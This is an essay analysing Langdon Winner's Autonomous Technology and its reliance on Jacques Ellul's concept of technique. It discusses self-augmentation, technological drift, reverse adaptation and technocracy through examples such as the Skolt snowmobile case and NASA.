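# Langdon Winner's Autonomous Technology (1977) and its debt to Jacques Ellul

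## What did Ellul claim, and why did Winner take it up?

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) studies the belief that technology has escaped human control. Winner, an American political theorist, asks where the belief comes from, what people mean by it and how much of it is true. He takes his central term from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian whose best-known book, *The Technological Society*, came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Ellul held that the efficient methods of modern life have grown into a single complex that develops by its own laws, while people adapt to it. Winner found Ellul's formulations idiosyncratic and often flawed, but still started from them. Almost fifty years later, in *Effective Resistance to Technology*, a paper for the Jacques Ellul Society, Winner (2024) was still asking whether Ellul's account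 rules out resistance.

### Technique and its autonomy

Ellul grew up poor in Bordeaux, where his father was often out of work. As a student in 1930 he read Marx and found an explanation for the family's poverty. Soon afterwards he turned to Protestant Christianity. After the war he served briefly on the Bordeaux city council and came away convinced that politicians are powerless against government bureaucracy. Samuel Matlack, who tells this story in *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, describes Marx as the dominant influence on Ellul's sociology throughout. But Ellul thought Marx's focus on capital was out of date, and that technique was now the most important fact about modern society.

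Ellul used "technique" (*la technique*) to mean "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", relative to the stage a society has reached, in every field of human activity. Machines are the model for technique but only a part of it. It also includes bureaucratic procedure and methods of teaching, advertising and counselling. Elwell (2026), in *The Technological System*, divides technique into physical technologies, organisational practices and the habits of mind that put efficiency first. People turn a traditional practice into technique when they make it conscious, hand it to specialists and calculate the most effective way of doing it. Matlack, in The New Atlantis, gives the example of standardised testing in American schools. Once the tests exist, everyone works to meet the standard and loses sight of the purpose of the schooling.

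Ellul thought technique was ancient but became dominant only with the Industrial Revolution. He attributed its rise to conditions that came together in the nineteenth century: accumulated scientific knowledge, a growing population, a stable but adaptable economy, a general will to exploit technical possibilities, and what he called social plasticity, a society's readiness to give up its taboos and traditional groups.

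Ellul listed seven characteristics of technique, among them rationality, worldwide spread and self-augmentation (growth by combining its own earlier results, with little decisive human intervention). The one that mattered most to Winner was autonomy. Ellul wrote that technique is "a reality in itself, self-sufficient, with its own special laws". He meant that it causes economic and political change more than it results from it, and that it "tolerates no judgment from without", moral judgment included. For example, he argued that industry and the armed forces adopted automation because it had become technically possible, and that the apparent economic or political reasons came afterwards. He accepted that people run machines, build roads and print newspapers. On his account, they govern particular techniques and adapt to each one as they do so, but nobody governs technique as a whole.

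The computer is an awkward case for Ellul. Elwell notes that Ellul plays down the role of governments and economic organisations in innovation, and points out that the Allied forces' need for artillery calculations drove the computer's early development. Ellul could answer that the technical system also shapes the aims of elites, including generals. That would defend his thesis, but it would also make it hard to say what evidence could count against the thesis.

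Ellul concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." Winner explains the idea through Immanuel Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives itself, and heteronomous when external laws, such as the laws of nature, rule it. To call technology autonomous is then to say that no external law governs it, not even human will, which one would expect to govern a tool. In Ellul's eyes, Winner says, people lack whatever autonomy technique has. This does not follow from technology's autonomy alone, since people might fail to govern technology and still govern themselves in the rest of their lives. But Ellul defines technique so broadly that it covers every field of activity, which leaves no other part of life where they could do so.

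French readers all but ignored the book. It reached America through the novelist Aldous Huxley, who recommended it to John Wilkinson, who later translated it. In March 1962 the editors of the Encyclopædia Britannica held a conference on technology in Santa Barbara, California. Ellul did not attend but sent an essay summarising his argument. According to *The New Atlantis*, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought the notion of technique too broad. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt attributed Ellul's pessimism to a reliance on printed material. Winner attributes the American interest partly to timing, because the translation appeared just as computers and systems analysis were becoming widely debated in public.

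### Berkeley and the machine

Winner studied political theory at the University of California at Berkeley in those years. He recalls in the preface that the university's leaders had defined it as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service, a "multiversity". He came to see this as an example of technological politics, his name for the theory that large technical systems set the terms of political life, whoever formally rules. The model broke down over civil rights, Vietnam, racism and militarism. Lectures on Thucydides or Hobbes seemed to bear directly on whatever people were disputing in the plaza outside.

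Winner traces the subject of the book to a speech given on the steps of Sproul Hall in December 1964. The speaker, whom the preface leaves unnamed, told the crowd that a time comes when the operation of the machine is so odious that "you've got to put your bodies upon the gears and upon the wheels" and make it stop. Winner heard a contradiction in this that later events made clear to him, which is that one may have to fight institutions for which one also has considerable affection. The speaker also wanted the crowd to send a message to the people who ran the machine and the people who owned it. He took for granted that there was someone to receive the message, an assumption that Winner would question and that, on Ellul's account, may be false.

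Winner contrasts Ellul with Marx. Marx described the factory as a mechanical monster with workers for appendages, and Winner credits him with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology. But Marx thought the capitalist class held the mastery that workers had lost, while Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought no one held it. As Winner presents their view, an elite may be privileged, but this proves only that it has "a comfortable seat for the ride". He recalls that Edgar Allan Poe went to see a famous chess-playing automaton in 1835 and correctly deduced that a man was inside. If Poe were investigating today, Winner suggests, he would probably find the box empty.

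### A broad word and a loose label

Critics such as Piel had complained that Ellul's definition of technique is too broad and nowhere near the meaning of the English word "technology". Winner disagrees, pointing out that the English word has become just as broad. The 1909 edition of *Webster's* unabridged dictionary defined it as industrial science, the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961 the definition covered all the means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture, and Winner thinks even that too narrow for a time when people also speak of technologies for altering states of mind. Ellul's term therefore fits what English speakers already talk about. Winner's one reservation is that "absolute efficiency" may cause difficulties.

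This defence shows only that Ellul's usage is no stranger than everyone else's, and Winner himself remarks that a word which means everything risks meaning nothing. He divides the field into four parts. He uses *apparatus* for tools and machines, *technique* (in a much narrower sense than Ellul's) for skills and procedures, *organization* for technical social arrangements such as factories and bureaucracies, and *network* for systems that link people and apparatus over great distances. He also sees the vagueness of "technology" as a symptom of the lack of a common vocabulary, which leaves people either loving technology or hating it. When he suggested to engineers and managers that television might be structured in other ways than as nationwide corporate networks, some took it as a wish to go back to the Middle Ages.

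*Autonomous technology* is also a deliberately loose term. Winner uses it as a general label for all claims that technology is somehow out of human control, and says that his usage stems most directly from Ellul's autonomous technique. Ellul was making a claim about the modern world, whereas Winner collects such claims, which may be true, false or confused. He includes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote that technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who warned that people were becoming servants of the machine they had made. He also includes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse, but he is interested in the fact that Speer's audience found it intelligible.

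Some writers thought this whole line of inquiry was a mistake. George Kateb, a defender of utopian thought, saw only fear and hatred of the machine in it. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, objected that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that the picture of a runaway weapons system leaves people less able to do anything about it. Winner grants that these criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his approach is one-sided. He replies that the usual ways of talking about politics and technology obscure some significant questions, and that the most vivid complaints are a good place to look for them.

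### Three beliefs about mastery

People call a thing out of control only if they expected to control it. Winner traces that expectation to a long Western habit of thinking of tools as slaves and of nature as something to conquer. Francis Bacon, its most famous early advocate, ranked the extension of human power over nature above every political ambition. The habit rests on three beliefs: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is neutral, so its benefit or harm depends on how people use it. Winner calls all three conspicuously reasonable, then explains why so many modern writers have come to doubt them.

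The belief that people understand what they make has a good argument behind it. Makers know how the parts fit together because they designed them, and they could not have built the thing without valid knowledge. Aristotle ranked craft above mere experience on similar grounds, since the craftsman knows the reason why. But this argument applies only to makers, and modern people live mostly among things that somebody else made. Each expert understands a small segment, and most people are helpless when something needs repair. Winner admits that the question of how thoroughly people know their technology is ambiguous. Someone presumably understands each component, but it has become rare for anyone to have a view of the whole. He takes this to be what people mean by the common complaint, "I do not understand what is happening around me."

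Winner lists cases that challenge the assumption that people control their tools because they design them for purposes they already have. He cites weapons systems, freeways and communications networks that appear to expand by inherent momentum, innovations with consequences that nobody intended, and technical systems that respond only to their own internal requirements. Even the managers of large systems, he adds, needed another layer of sophisticated technology to coordinate the networks they already had. These are different problems, because an owner can fully control a device that has unforeseen side effects, while a system closed to all outside direction is literally out of control. Winner does not yet separate them, and at this stage he is mostly reporting other observers' accounts.

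Winner's evidence against the neutrality of tools is uneven. He cites Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, as a distinguished technocrat who discovered that mammoth technical systems could not do their basic jobs, such as winning a war or rebuilding cities. Winner calls such technologies "tools without handles". This is weak evidence against neutrality, since a useless tool can still be neutral. His stronger argument is that technologies promote some ends and damage or destroy others. He asks who would say that the technologies of the industrial age were neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. He also observes that when people restate a goal in technical terms, they often lose a crucial part of it and substitute a requirement of the technique, a process he later names reverse adaptation.

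Winner concedes that not everyone feels this loss of mastery, and that people who feel well served by technical systems will find such observations of little help. He adds that every bureaucrat and expert he has met complained of having no real power. This evidence is anecdotal, and people with considerable power also have reasons to make that complaint.

### The rational core

At the end of his opening chapter, Winner returns to Ellul and says that *The Technological Society*, "more than any other single work", is the starting point for his questions. He considers it scarcely the last word, but says it conveys how central technology is to what is at stake in the twentieth century. He then takes up two charges against Ellul's way of writing. One is reification, the treatment of an abstraction as a thing. Winner answers that social scientists do the same with "society", "family" and "bureaucracy",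 and could hardly do otherwise. This defends Ellul's use of an abstract noun but does little to justify the verbs he attaches to it, since one can speak of a bureaucracy without saying that it pursues, advocates or tolerates anything.

Critics also accuse Ellul of anthropomorphism because his verbs make technique act like a person. Winner thinks they have stumbled on Ellul's main thesis, that people have invested their lives in methods, machines and organisations and must now move in unison with them. Technique looks human in Ellul's prose because humans have become "technomorphic". Winner had prepared the point with fiction, above all E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground, depend on a Machine for everything and have shrunk in body and mind. On this reading, when Ellul writes that technique decides or demands something, he is describing figuratively what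 people have handed over to it, and readers can then ask how people actually depend on it.

Winner proposes to look in all such claims for "the rational core of what are sometimes less than rational positions". He will ask when people have reported that technology is out of control, which experiences prompted the reports, and whether the reports are in any way valid. His chapters cover technological change, the origins of the West's technological dynamism, technocracy (rule by technical experts), technological politics, and responsibility in large and complex institutions. He declines to say in general whether technology is out of control. He says a reasonable answer has to go topic by topic, because some of the dilemmas are more crucial than others and some of the formulations more substantial. His first topic is the claim that technological change runs on its own momentum.

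## Where does Winner defend Ellul, and why does drift replace determinism?

Winner finds that the same books describe technological change in two incompatible ways, as a process with its own momentum and as a series of human choices. The economic historian W. W. Rostow, for example, compared industrialisation to an aircraft taking off, but also held that societies have considerable choice about the forms it takes. Voluntarism, the view that people freely choose the course of technological change, fits common sense because inventors, investors and governments are active at every step. But it does not explain how so many free decisions produce a process that the same scholars call irreversible and inevitable.

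Winner defends Ellul by comparing him with mainstream scholars of modernisation, who also call it dynamic, universal and inevitable. He thinks these attributes cover most of what Ellul claims about technique. Ellul differs most visibly in disliking the result, and many readers dismissed him as a pessimist. Critics said that pessimism leads to inaction and so supports the status quo. Winner replies that optimism also supports it, by leading to activity within existing arrangements, and that the critics' standard would require discarding Aeschylus, Shakespeare and Freud. This answers the complaint about Ellul's pessimism but doesn't show that he was right, since he and the modernisation scholars could share a mistake.

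Winner had already answered the charges that Ellul treats an abstraction as a thing and then as a person. Ellul is also misread as thinking that nothing could be done. In his foreword for American readers, he asked them to keep in mind that things will go as he describes "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself", or if some other decisive event does not intervene.

### Self-augmentation

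Ellul's argument for self-augmentation, the growth of technique out of its own earlier results, begins with organised effort. People in every trade believe in technical improvement and work at it together, so small advances pile up. Once enough of them are in place, almost any trained person who tackles the next problem will solve it, and individual genius matters very little. An advance in one field also makes others possible elsewhere, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Ellul concluded that technical progress is geometric, not arithmetic. A single technique may run into barriers, but he saw no limit to the growth of the whole. (The argument gives a reason to expect acceleration, but not any particular rate, since most combinations of techniques are useless.)

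Winner restates this as an "if... then" argument with three conditions:

- people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations;
- every technical field has an organised social system for producing them;
- there are existing technical forms to modify and combine.

If all of these hold, Winner says, the rapid expansion of technique is assured. I think this is the most useful thing he does for Ellul, because it removes the mystery from technique's growth. It also changes the claim, because willingness is a human attitude that a society could in principle lose, so the growth is no longer a law of technique. Winner accepts this and describes self-augmentation as the work of thousands of people, supported by some of their most cherished beliefs. He denies that any outcome is absolutely inevitable.

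His main evidence that individuals matter so little is simultaneous discovery. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found that two or more people had independently arrived at the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law at about the same time. If Alexander Graham Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray or somebody else would soon have done so. Kroeber called inventions "culturally determined", meaning only that the state of a culture has a definable relation to the making of a particular invention.

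Winner objects that writers who describe machines as an evolving species assume that individuals are insignificant instead of showing it. Their categories have no place for human agents, so they conclude that humans play no part. The same objection could be made to Ellul, but Winner thinks he is in a stronger position because he follows a tradition in sociology founded by the French scholar Émile Durkheim. Durkheim held that society is more than the sum of its members, and that one should explain a social fact, such as a suicide rate, by earlier social facts and not by states of individual consciousness. Ellul treats technical progress in the same way. He does not deny that individuals act freely or that governments choose which research to fund, but he claims that such choices make no difference at the level of the whole.

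Both men meant this as a claim about reality as well as a method. Winner therefore proposes, as a test, that if self-augmentation is real, some of the people caught up in it should have noticed.

### Heisenberg and the bomb

Werner Heisenberg and other German scientists were in Allied captivity in 1945 when they learned that the United States had dropped an atom bomb on Hiroshima. One of them, Otto Hahn, had discovered the fission of uranium, and he was so shaken that the others feared he would harm himself. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked whether they all shared the guilt. Heisenberg thought not, because individual scientists are replaceable. If Einstein had not found relativity, Poincaré or Lorentz might have, and if Hahn had not found fission, Fermi or Joliot perhaps would have a few years later. Heisenberg thought the worst thing was that it had all been so unavoidable.

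Winner finds the same thought in Norbert Wiener and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that suppressing the new science would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Oppenheimer told a security hearing in 1954 that the 1951 design for the hydrogen bomb was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Winner also mentions the molecular biologists who suspended part of their research on DNA in 1974 and 1975. He stresses how short the pause was, but it shows that a scientific community can stop when it wants to.

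This evidence supports less than Winner takes from it. Heisenberg reconstructed the conversation from memory, and he had worked on Germany's uranium research, so he had a reason to think that individuals bear little special responsibility. Winner rejected Albert Speer's appeal to runaway technology as an excuse, but he does not challenge Heisenberg in the same way. Heisenberg's examples also concern discoveries, and the fact that someone would have found fission by 1942 or so does not mean that someone would have built a bomb, which took a government and an enormous wartime project. Evidence of restraint is hard to find, too. Winner admits in a note that the suppression of research for reasons of conscience might never become known, and that he has met scientists who claimed to have abandoned work for fear of its military uses.

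### Where Ellul goes wrong

Winner does not accept Ellul's account of how science and technology develop. Ellul held that science had become an instrument of technique and that the two were no longer really distinct. Winner answers that they overlap but remain separate, since science is a way of knowing and technology a kind of practice. Ellul describes discovery as a steady, rational accumulation, whereas historians such as Thomas Kuhn had found conflict and radical changes of direction. Ellul also fails to separate invention, which happens in the laboratory, from innovation, which happens when people put a discovery to use.

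Winner considers most such criticism "small potatoes" because it leaves Ellul's conclusions about the whole untouched. He seems right about the criticism of steady accumulation, since growth can be exponential overall and still irregular in detail, but wrong about the criticism concerning invention and innovation. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine that remained a toy, so an invention can exist for centuries without changing how anyone lives. If discovery is nearly inevitable but its use is not, a society could intervene before a discovery is put to use, a possibility Ellul overlooks.

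Ellul believed that the Greeks deliberately restrained technique out of respect for moderation, and that medieval Christians asked of every innovation whether it was righteous. Winner agrees that neither culture's ideals did much to encourage innovation, but doubts that they held it back. Plato complained in the *Gorgias* that Athens's leaders had stuffed the city with harbours, docks and walls, which suggests that they had ignored people like him. Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, traced the roots of the industrial revolution to medieval inventions. Winner does find some cases of suppression, but the motives look more mundane. In 1578 the council of Nuremberg destroyed a lathe because its maker, Hans Spaichl, had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith, and guilds often tried to block inventions that might disrupt their trades.

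Ellul's case rests on a contrast with the past. He dates the dominance of technique to modern times and thinks people today are "differently determined" from their ancestors, not more determined. Winner therefore says that Ellul is not a technological determinist in the strict sense. But if moral ideals never restrained technique very effectively, the social and economic conditions that Ellul lists have to explain its rise to dominance, and Winner finds his treatment of them superficial. Winner also objects that Ellul overstates his case by explaining war and totalitarianism largely by the modern obsession with technique.

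### What is left of determinism

Technological determinism, in its strong form, is the view that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting every pattern of social life, and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. The anthropologist Leslie White was one of the few to defend it openly. He pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that each layer shapes those above it.

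Winner rejects determinism mainly because nobody can prove it. Climate, religion, markets and politics also change societies, and no one can reliably isolate one factor as primary. Societies also shape their tools, as Japanese tools reflect Japanese traditions. But he is just as impatient with people who make this point and then declare that society is free to choose. The medieval historian Lynn White wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". Winner thinks such remarks reassure people but don't explain how railways or electrification came to reshape their lives.

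He builds a weaker version out of Marx. Marx wrote that the hand mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam mill one with the industrial capitalist, which sounds like the strong form. Winner thinks Marx's attempt at a predictive science of history failed, but that several of his observations survive:

- Each generation inherits tools, machines and sources of energy that it did not choose, and has to live with them.
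- Technologies change what people need. Once a society organises travel around cars and aircraft, the general need to get about becomes a need for access to them.
- Social arrangements adjust to new technology piecemeal, in Marx's phrase "behind the backs" of the people involved, so that an occasion for choosing the overall result never comes up.

Winner uses the example of an oil spill. Aristotle Onassis chose to build supertankers, and his engineers chose their design. But when a badly built tanker breaks up on the rocks, it makes little sense to say that "we" chose the ship, the company, the conditions under which it sailed and the wreck. Winner adds that a few people make choices that bind the many. That point is as much about unequal power as technology, and a critic could say that unequal power explains most of the example.

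A better case is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile for fishing trips in the 1960s, and herders soon adopted snowmobiles because they were faster than sleds and skis. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and the reindeer went wild. Herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups put pregnant females under strain. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, and many families sold their animals and left herding. Some became wage labourers or unemployed, a status their society had not known before. Those who adapted well acquired washing machines, telephones and chain saws, and came to need them. Winner reports that a highly egalitarian community became unequal very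 quickly.

The Skolt herders knew exactly what they wanted the snowmobile for when they chose it, but they did not choose the other changes that followed. Pelto found that neither technological nor cultural determinism explained the outcome, because individual differences in strength, skill and temperament affected who did well. Winner agrees, but refuses to conclude that the Skolts chose their new society. After adopting the snowmobile, they mostly adapted to conditions it had already changed.

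Later research supports this modest reading and counts against the strong one, since the same machine can transform one herding society and not another. *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* identifies mechanisation and the centralisation of herding as the two main causes of cultural change in the community. These Skolts had also lost their home territory to the Soviet Union after the Second World War and resettled in Finland, so their society was already disrupted when the snowmobile arrived. Stammler, in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra*, argues that the snowmobile had no comparable revolutionary effect on the Russian tundra.

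### Technological drift

Winner comes to doubt that "determinism" is the right word. He cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought technological determinism was a problem of a particular epoch in which people have unleashed technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding it. Winner proposes to call this condition "technological drift", in which change accumulates from many innovations whose combined results nobody foresaw, chose or controlled.

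Drift happens roughly because people develop each technology for a narrow purpose and judge it by whether it serves that purpose. The technologies then interact with one another and with the rest of society in ways that no person or institution has anticipated. Except in an emergency, almost nobody has the means to regulate the combined effect. Everyone involved may therefore be in full control of their own device without anyone having chosen the overall direction.

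Some of this uncertainty is ancient, and no amount of care would remove it. Solon warned the Athenians that nobody can tell how an action will end. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist whom Winner relies on most here, argued that action has no natural limits because every reaction sets off another. She thought scientists were the true actors of the modern age because they start processes in nature and society whose outcome nobody can predict.

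But Winner does not think it explains most of what people call unintended consequences. Anyone could have seen that cities were becoming noisier and acted before the noise damaged people's health. He says that such effects are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them. He then makes the stronger claim that everyone knows technology does more than its makers intend, and counts on it. People expect pleasant surprises and accept the unpleasant ones. Insisting on knowing in advance what the computer would do to civilised life would have gone against normal practice, and people call the accumulated results progress. Winner calls this "voluntary determinism". People submit willingly to the process, and it serves them as long as they do not ask about the outcome too early.

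I find the first half of this argument more convincing than the second. Inventors and investors do hope for uses they cannot yet name, but it does not follow that everyone else has agreed to the consequences. Even if the herders who bought the first machines had accepted some risk, the Skolt families who had to sell their reindeer had not agreed to an experiment. "Voluntary" may describe a culture's general attitude and still be wrong about many of the people in it.

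Drift also creates a problem for democratic politics. According to the pluralist theory then standard in American political science, people recognise their interests, organise and bargain. With a new technology, they often learn that their interests are at stake only after the harm has happened, when they can do little but ask for compensation. Winner calls this "barndoor closure". The favoured remedy was technology assessment, in which researchers would study the likely effects of new technologies and governments would encourage affected groups to organise in time. A National Academy of Sciences panel recommended something similar in 1969.

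Winner regards this as a patch. He thinks more data will not help people whose ideas of choice and control are confused to begin with. This is a little hard to reconcile with his own example of city noise, since if the damage was foreseeable, someone whose job was to foresee it might have helped. His better argument is about whether people are willing to act on a forecast. The same panel insisted that it was not looking for ways "to curb or restrain" technology, and an assessor who cannot recommend stopping anything can warn people about drift but do little to prevent it.

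### How much of this is Ellul?

Winner's passage on drift draws on Heilbroner, Arendt and Nietzsche's complaint that utilitarians see only five steps ahead. It does not name Ellul, but Winner's next chapter connects the idea to him. In Ellul's account, as Winner describes it there, the technological society came about through decentralised decisions by people who asked only whether a technique would work in the case before them, and nobody was responsible for the whole. Winner calls this trained narrowness the foundation of drift. Ellul's American publisher had used the word on the jacket of the 1964 edition, warning that all this happens "not by design but by drift".

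Drift and determinism still lead to different conclusions. In *The Technological Society* (1964), Ellul treated the technical world as "monolithic" and thought it vain to suppose that anyone could check or guide it. Winner instead describes many currents of innovation moving in several directions towards uncertain destinations, sustained partly by a habit of not asking where they lead. A society could change that habit, at least in part, and could restrain one technology without mastering technique as a whole. I would call drift a partial recasting of Ellul's theory, because Winner keeps the account of how narrow decisions add up but drops the claim that they form one thing with its own laws.

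Drift covers the consequences of an innovation, but not the changes that must come first for the technology to work. Electrical appliances, for example, are useless until somebody builds power stations. Winner calls this requirement the technological imperative, and it becomes central when he turns from technological change to politics.

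## What is reverse adaptation, and who is in control when it happens?

Under the technological imperative, people have to rearrange a technology's surroundings before it can work. Some of the conditions are instrumental, because the device depends on other devices, trained people and organisations. Others are economic, because the device requires a supply of something that people did not previously need in that way. For example, there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them.

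Each requirement tends to bring others. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, when textile machines created a demand for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, which took more coal to make. Moving all these goods called for railways and steamships, which needed more iron and fuel. Ellul had described the same pattern as "the necessary linking together of techniques". Winner finds nothing mysterious in it, because anyone who chooses a means to a result must also supply whatever that means requires.

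The adaptation can even come before the technology. Governments that want to industrialise study countries that have already done so and try to create the preconditions, which may mean weakening old family ties and hierarchies.

Winner thinks the imperative also becomes a moral standard. Once people depend on electricity for the necessities of life, anyone who opposes a new power station looks stupid or malicious. But people who depend on electricity need only some supply of it. Their dependence doesn't explain why the amount they want keeps growing, or why they stop asking what it is for. Winner tries to explain both with his idea of reverse adaptation.

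### How ends come to fit the means

Reverse adaptation is Winner's name for what happens when people adjust their ends to match the character of the available means. On the ordinary view of tools, a person starts with an end, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result by the original end. Winner thinks this is the exception in modern technical life. Most people take part in a large system at only one point, usually as consumers, who enjoy the product but have no say in its goals or design.

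Efficiency and speed make sense as standards for an assembly line, but people who work by them all day come to apply them to leisure, learning and conversation too. Winner's example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which treated reading as a way to take in the most information per minute. By that measure, following Nietzsche's advice to go for a walk and think about what you have read is a waste of time.

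Winner describes two mechanisms, one psychological and one institutional. Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans, argued that their society demanded so much problem-solving and self-control that this side of the personality came to dominate play, fantasy and feeling. Institutions can also set up choices so that priorities change without anyone deciding to change them. For example, an official of the College Entrance Examination Board, which ran standardised admissions tests for American colleges, reported a warning from teachers that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it.

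Winner takes much of this from Ellul, who argued that people still talk about happiness, liberty and justice but no longer examine what the words mean. They assume that they know their ends and concentrate on finding the best means. Winner adds that the wish to communicate, for instance, then becomes a need to maintain a national telephone network. Ellul also saw an irony in the history of economics. Economists had imagined a creature that only produced and consumed, and economic pressure was turning people into it just as economists began to admit that human beings were more complicated.

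The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who introduced Ellul's book to American readers, put the idea more briefly. He wrote that technique turns ends into means, because people come to value things they once prized for their own sake only as ways to achieve something else. It also turns means into ends, because know-how takes on "an ultimate value". Mars Hill Audio places this remark beside Winner's definition of reverse adaptation. Winner does not cite Merton in that passage, but speed reading fits both parts of the remark, because reading becomes a way of collecting information and speed becomes something to admire.

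In reverse adaptation, what people want changes, so they may get exactly what they now want and feel no disappointment, which makes the process hard to notice. Drift, by contrast, concerns results that nobody foresaw. The Skolt herders who lost their reindeer after the snowmobile arrived could still judge the outcome by their original ends, and they knew what they had lost.

Reverse adaptation is also hard to prove. People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds about what they want, and someone who once walked and now prefers to drive may have found something better. Winner's criterion is that people apply technical standards in areas of life where they would previously have rejected them as inappropriate. This assumes the earlier judgement was sounder, which he would have to show case by case.

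### How large systems secure their own conditions

Winner thinks reverse adaptation matters most in large technical systems, such as power networks and the aerospace industry. Their parts depend on one another, so a failure somewhere outside the managers' control can stop everything. Managers therefore try to bring suppliers, customers and prices into the plan. Eventually the goals that outsiders set become one more source of uncertainty, and managers try to control those as well. Winner describes five ways in which they do so:

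- They control their markets by buying up suppliers and outlets, using their size to set prices, or signing long contracts. Winner takes this from Galbraith, whose examples include General Motors and US Steel.
- They influence the public bodies that regulate them, as railways, oil companies and utilities have done. Winner thinks the best examples are themselves public agencies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers.
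- They look for a new mission when they have accomplished the old one.
- They use advertising and product design to shape the needs that they serve.
- They find or create a crisis, usually a threat or a shortage, that justifies expansion.

NASA is Winner's example of the search for a mission. After the moon landings, the agency proposed a space shuttle, a short-take-off aircraft system, expeditions to the planets and colonies among the asteroids. Winner thinks each proposal rested on the same argument, that the country should not let the aerospace "team" fall apart.

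Electricity shows how the other steps fit together, although Winner scatters the details over several chapters. The industry began by supplying power to homes and factories, a purpose that almost everyone accepted. Separate networks were costly and awkward to run, so engineers connected them. Households bought appliances and came to depend on the supply. Winner remarks that he votes for Consolidated Edison's entire network every time he switches on his electric typewriter. The utilities gained influence over their regulators, then spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of power while warning the public of an energy crisis. The obvious remedy was to expand the system with public support. By then the working goal was to keep the supply growing, and few people asked what the extra power was for. Winner calls the combination of advertised needs and announced shortages "double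 reverse adaptation".

Winner concedes that a shortage may be real, as the oil shortage of 1973 was after Arab producers cut their exports. He objects that the industry holds nearly all the information, so outsiders can see that there is a shortage but cannot easily ask about its causes or the alternatives. He also declines to call the advertised needs false, since people do have them, but he says these needs are not independent of the companies that meet them.

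Winner relies on familiar cases that he expects readers to recognise, and he doesn't claim that all large systems behave like this. He suggests working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending reflects reverse adaptation and how much reflects freely chosen ends, but he doesn't do this himself. His examples show that the process happens but give little idea of how common it is.

### What governs?

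Liberal political scientists and Marxists both ask who governs, though they disagree about the answer. Winner thinks they should also ask what governs, meaning whether the requirements of large technical systems determine how a society runs, whatever the character of the people in office. According to the theory of technological politics, they largely do. Politicians still deliberate, but existing systems have already set most of the agenda and narrowed the range of acceptable answers.

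Winner redefines technocracy as a condition in which public decisions serve the needs of existing systems, even if the people making the decisions have no technical training. For example, a senator who knows no engineering can vote for a new bomber because it will keep an aircraft factory open. Writers since Francis Bacon had imagined a government of scientists or engineers, and researchers had looked for such an elite in modern states, with mixed results. Winner thinks these researchers were looking for the wrong thing.

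The redefinition also separates Winner from Ellul, who expected the various techniques to come under the state's central planning, with a small elite of technicians in charge. Winner objects that large organisations are strong enough to resist being centrally planned. They ask the government for money, contracts and favourable laws without giving up control of their own affairs. He therefore expects several centres of power, with the large systems influencing the state.

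### Captives of other people

Seymour Melman argued that people are captives only of other people, an objection that applies directly to this theory. He made it in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) against the physicist Ralph Lapp, who doubted that the United States could still control its arms industry. Melman thought it more useful to identify the top decision-makers and find out how they exercise control. If he is right, asking "what governs?" instead of "who governs?" helps those who govern by drawing attention away from them.

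The five patterns seem to support Melman. In nearly every sentence about them, Winner makes "the system" the subject, writing that it seeks missions and discovers crises. He says he means the whole aggregate, with human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking". But replacing "the system" with managers, agency heads and shareholders would lose very little, since they have budgets, jobs and profits to protect. A charity that has achieved its original aim may look for a new one in the same way, without any large technology. Winner also mentions that people at Lockheed had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands, who accepted them, to secure a market for the company's aircraft.

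Winner replies that it makes little difference who is in control, because anyone in that position would have to take much the same steps. His main evidence is the Russian Revolution. In *State and Revolution*, Lenin promised that workers would take turns at administration and that the division of labour would eventually disappear. He also wanted to electrify the country and adopt the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work down into timed motions. Lenin saw no conflict between these aims. In Winner's judgement, the Soviet Union did remarkably well at production and military strength but failed miserably at worker control. The pattern of work had not changed much even though the means of production had changed hands.

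This is a good test in principle, because it changes the owners and keeps the technology. In practice, too many other causes were at work to isolate the technology's effect. Winner admits that war, economic crisis, factional conflict and the leaders' personalities all played a part, and a party determined to rule had its own reasons to keep power from the workers. Lenin also had to defend Taylor's methods against Menshevik critics, so some socialists at the time did not regard the methods as unavoidable.

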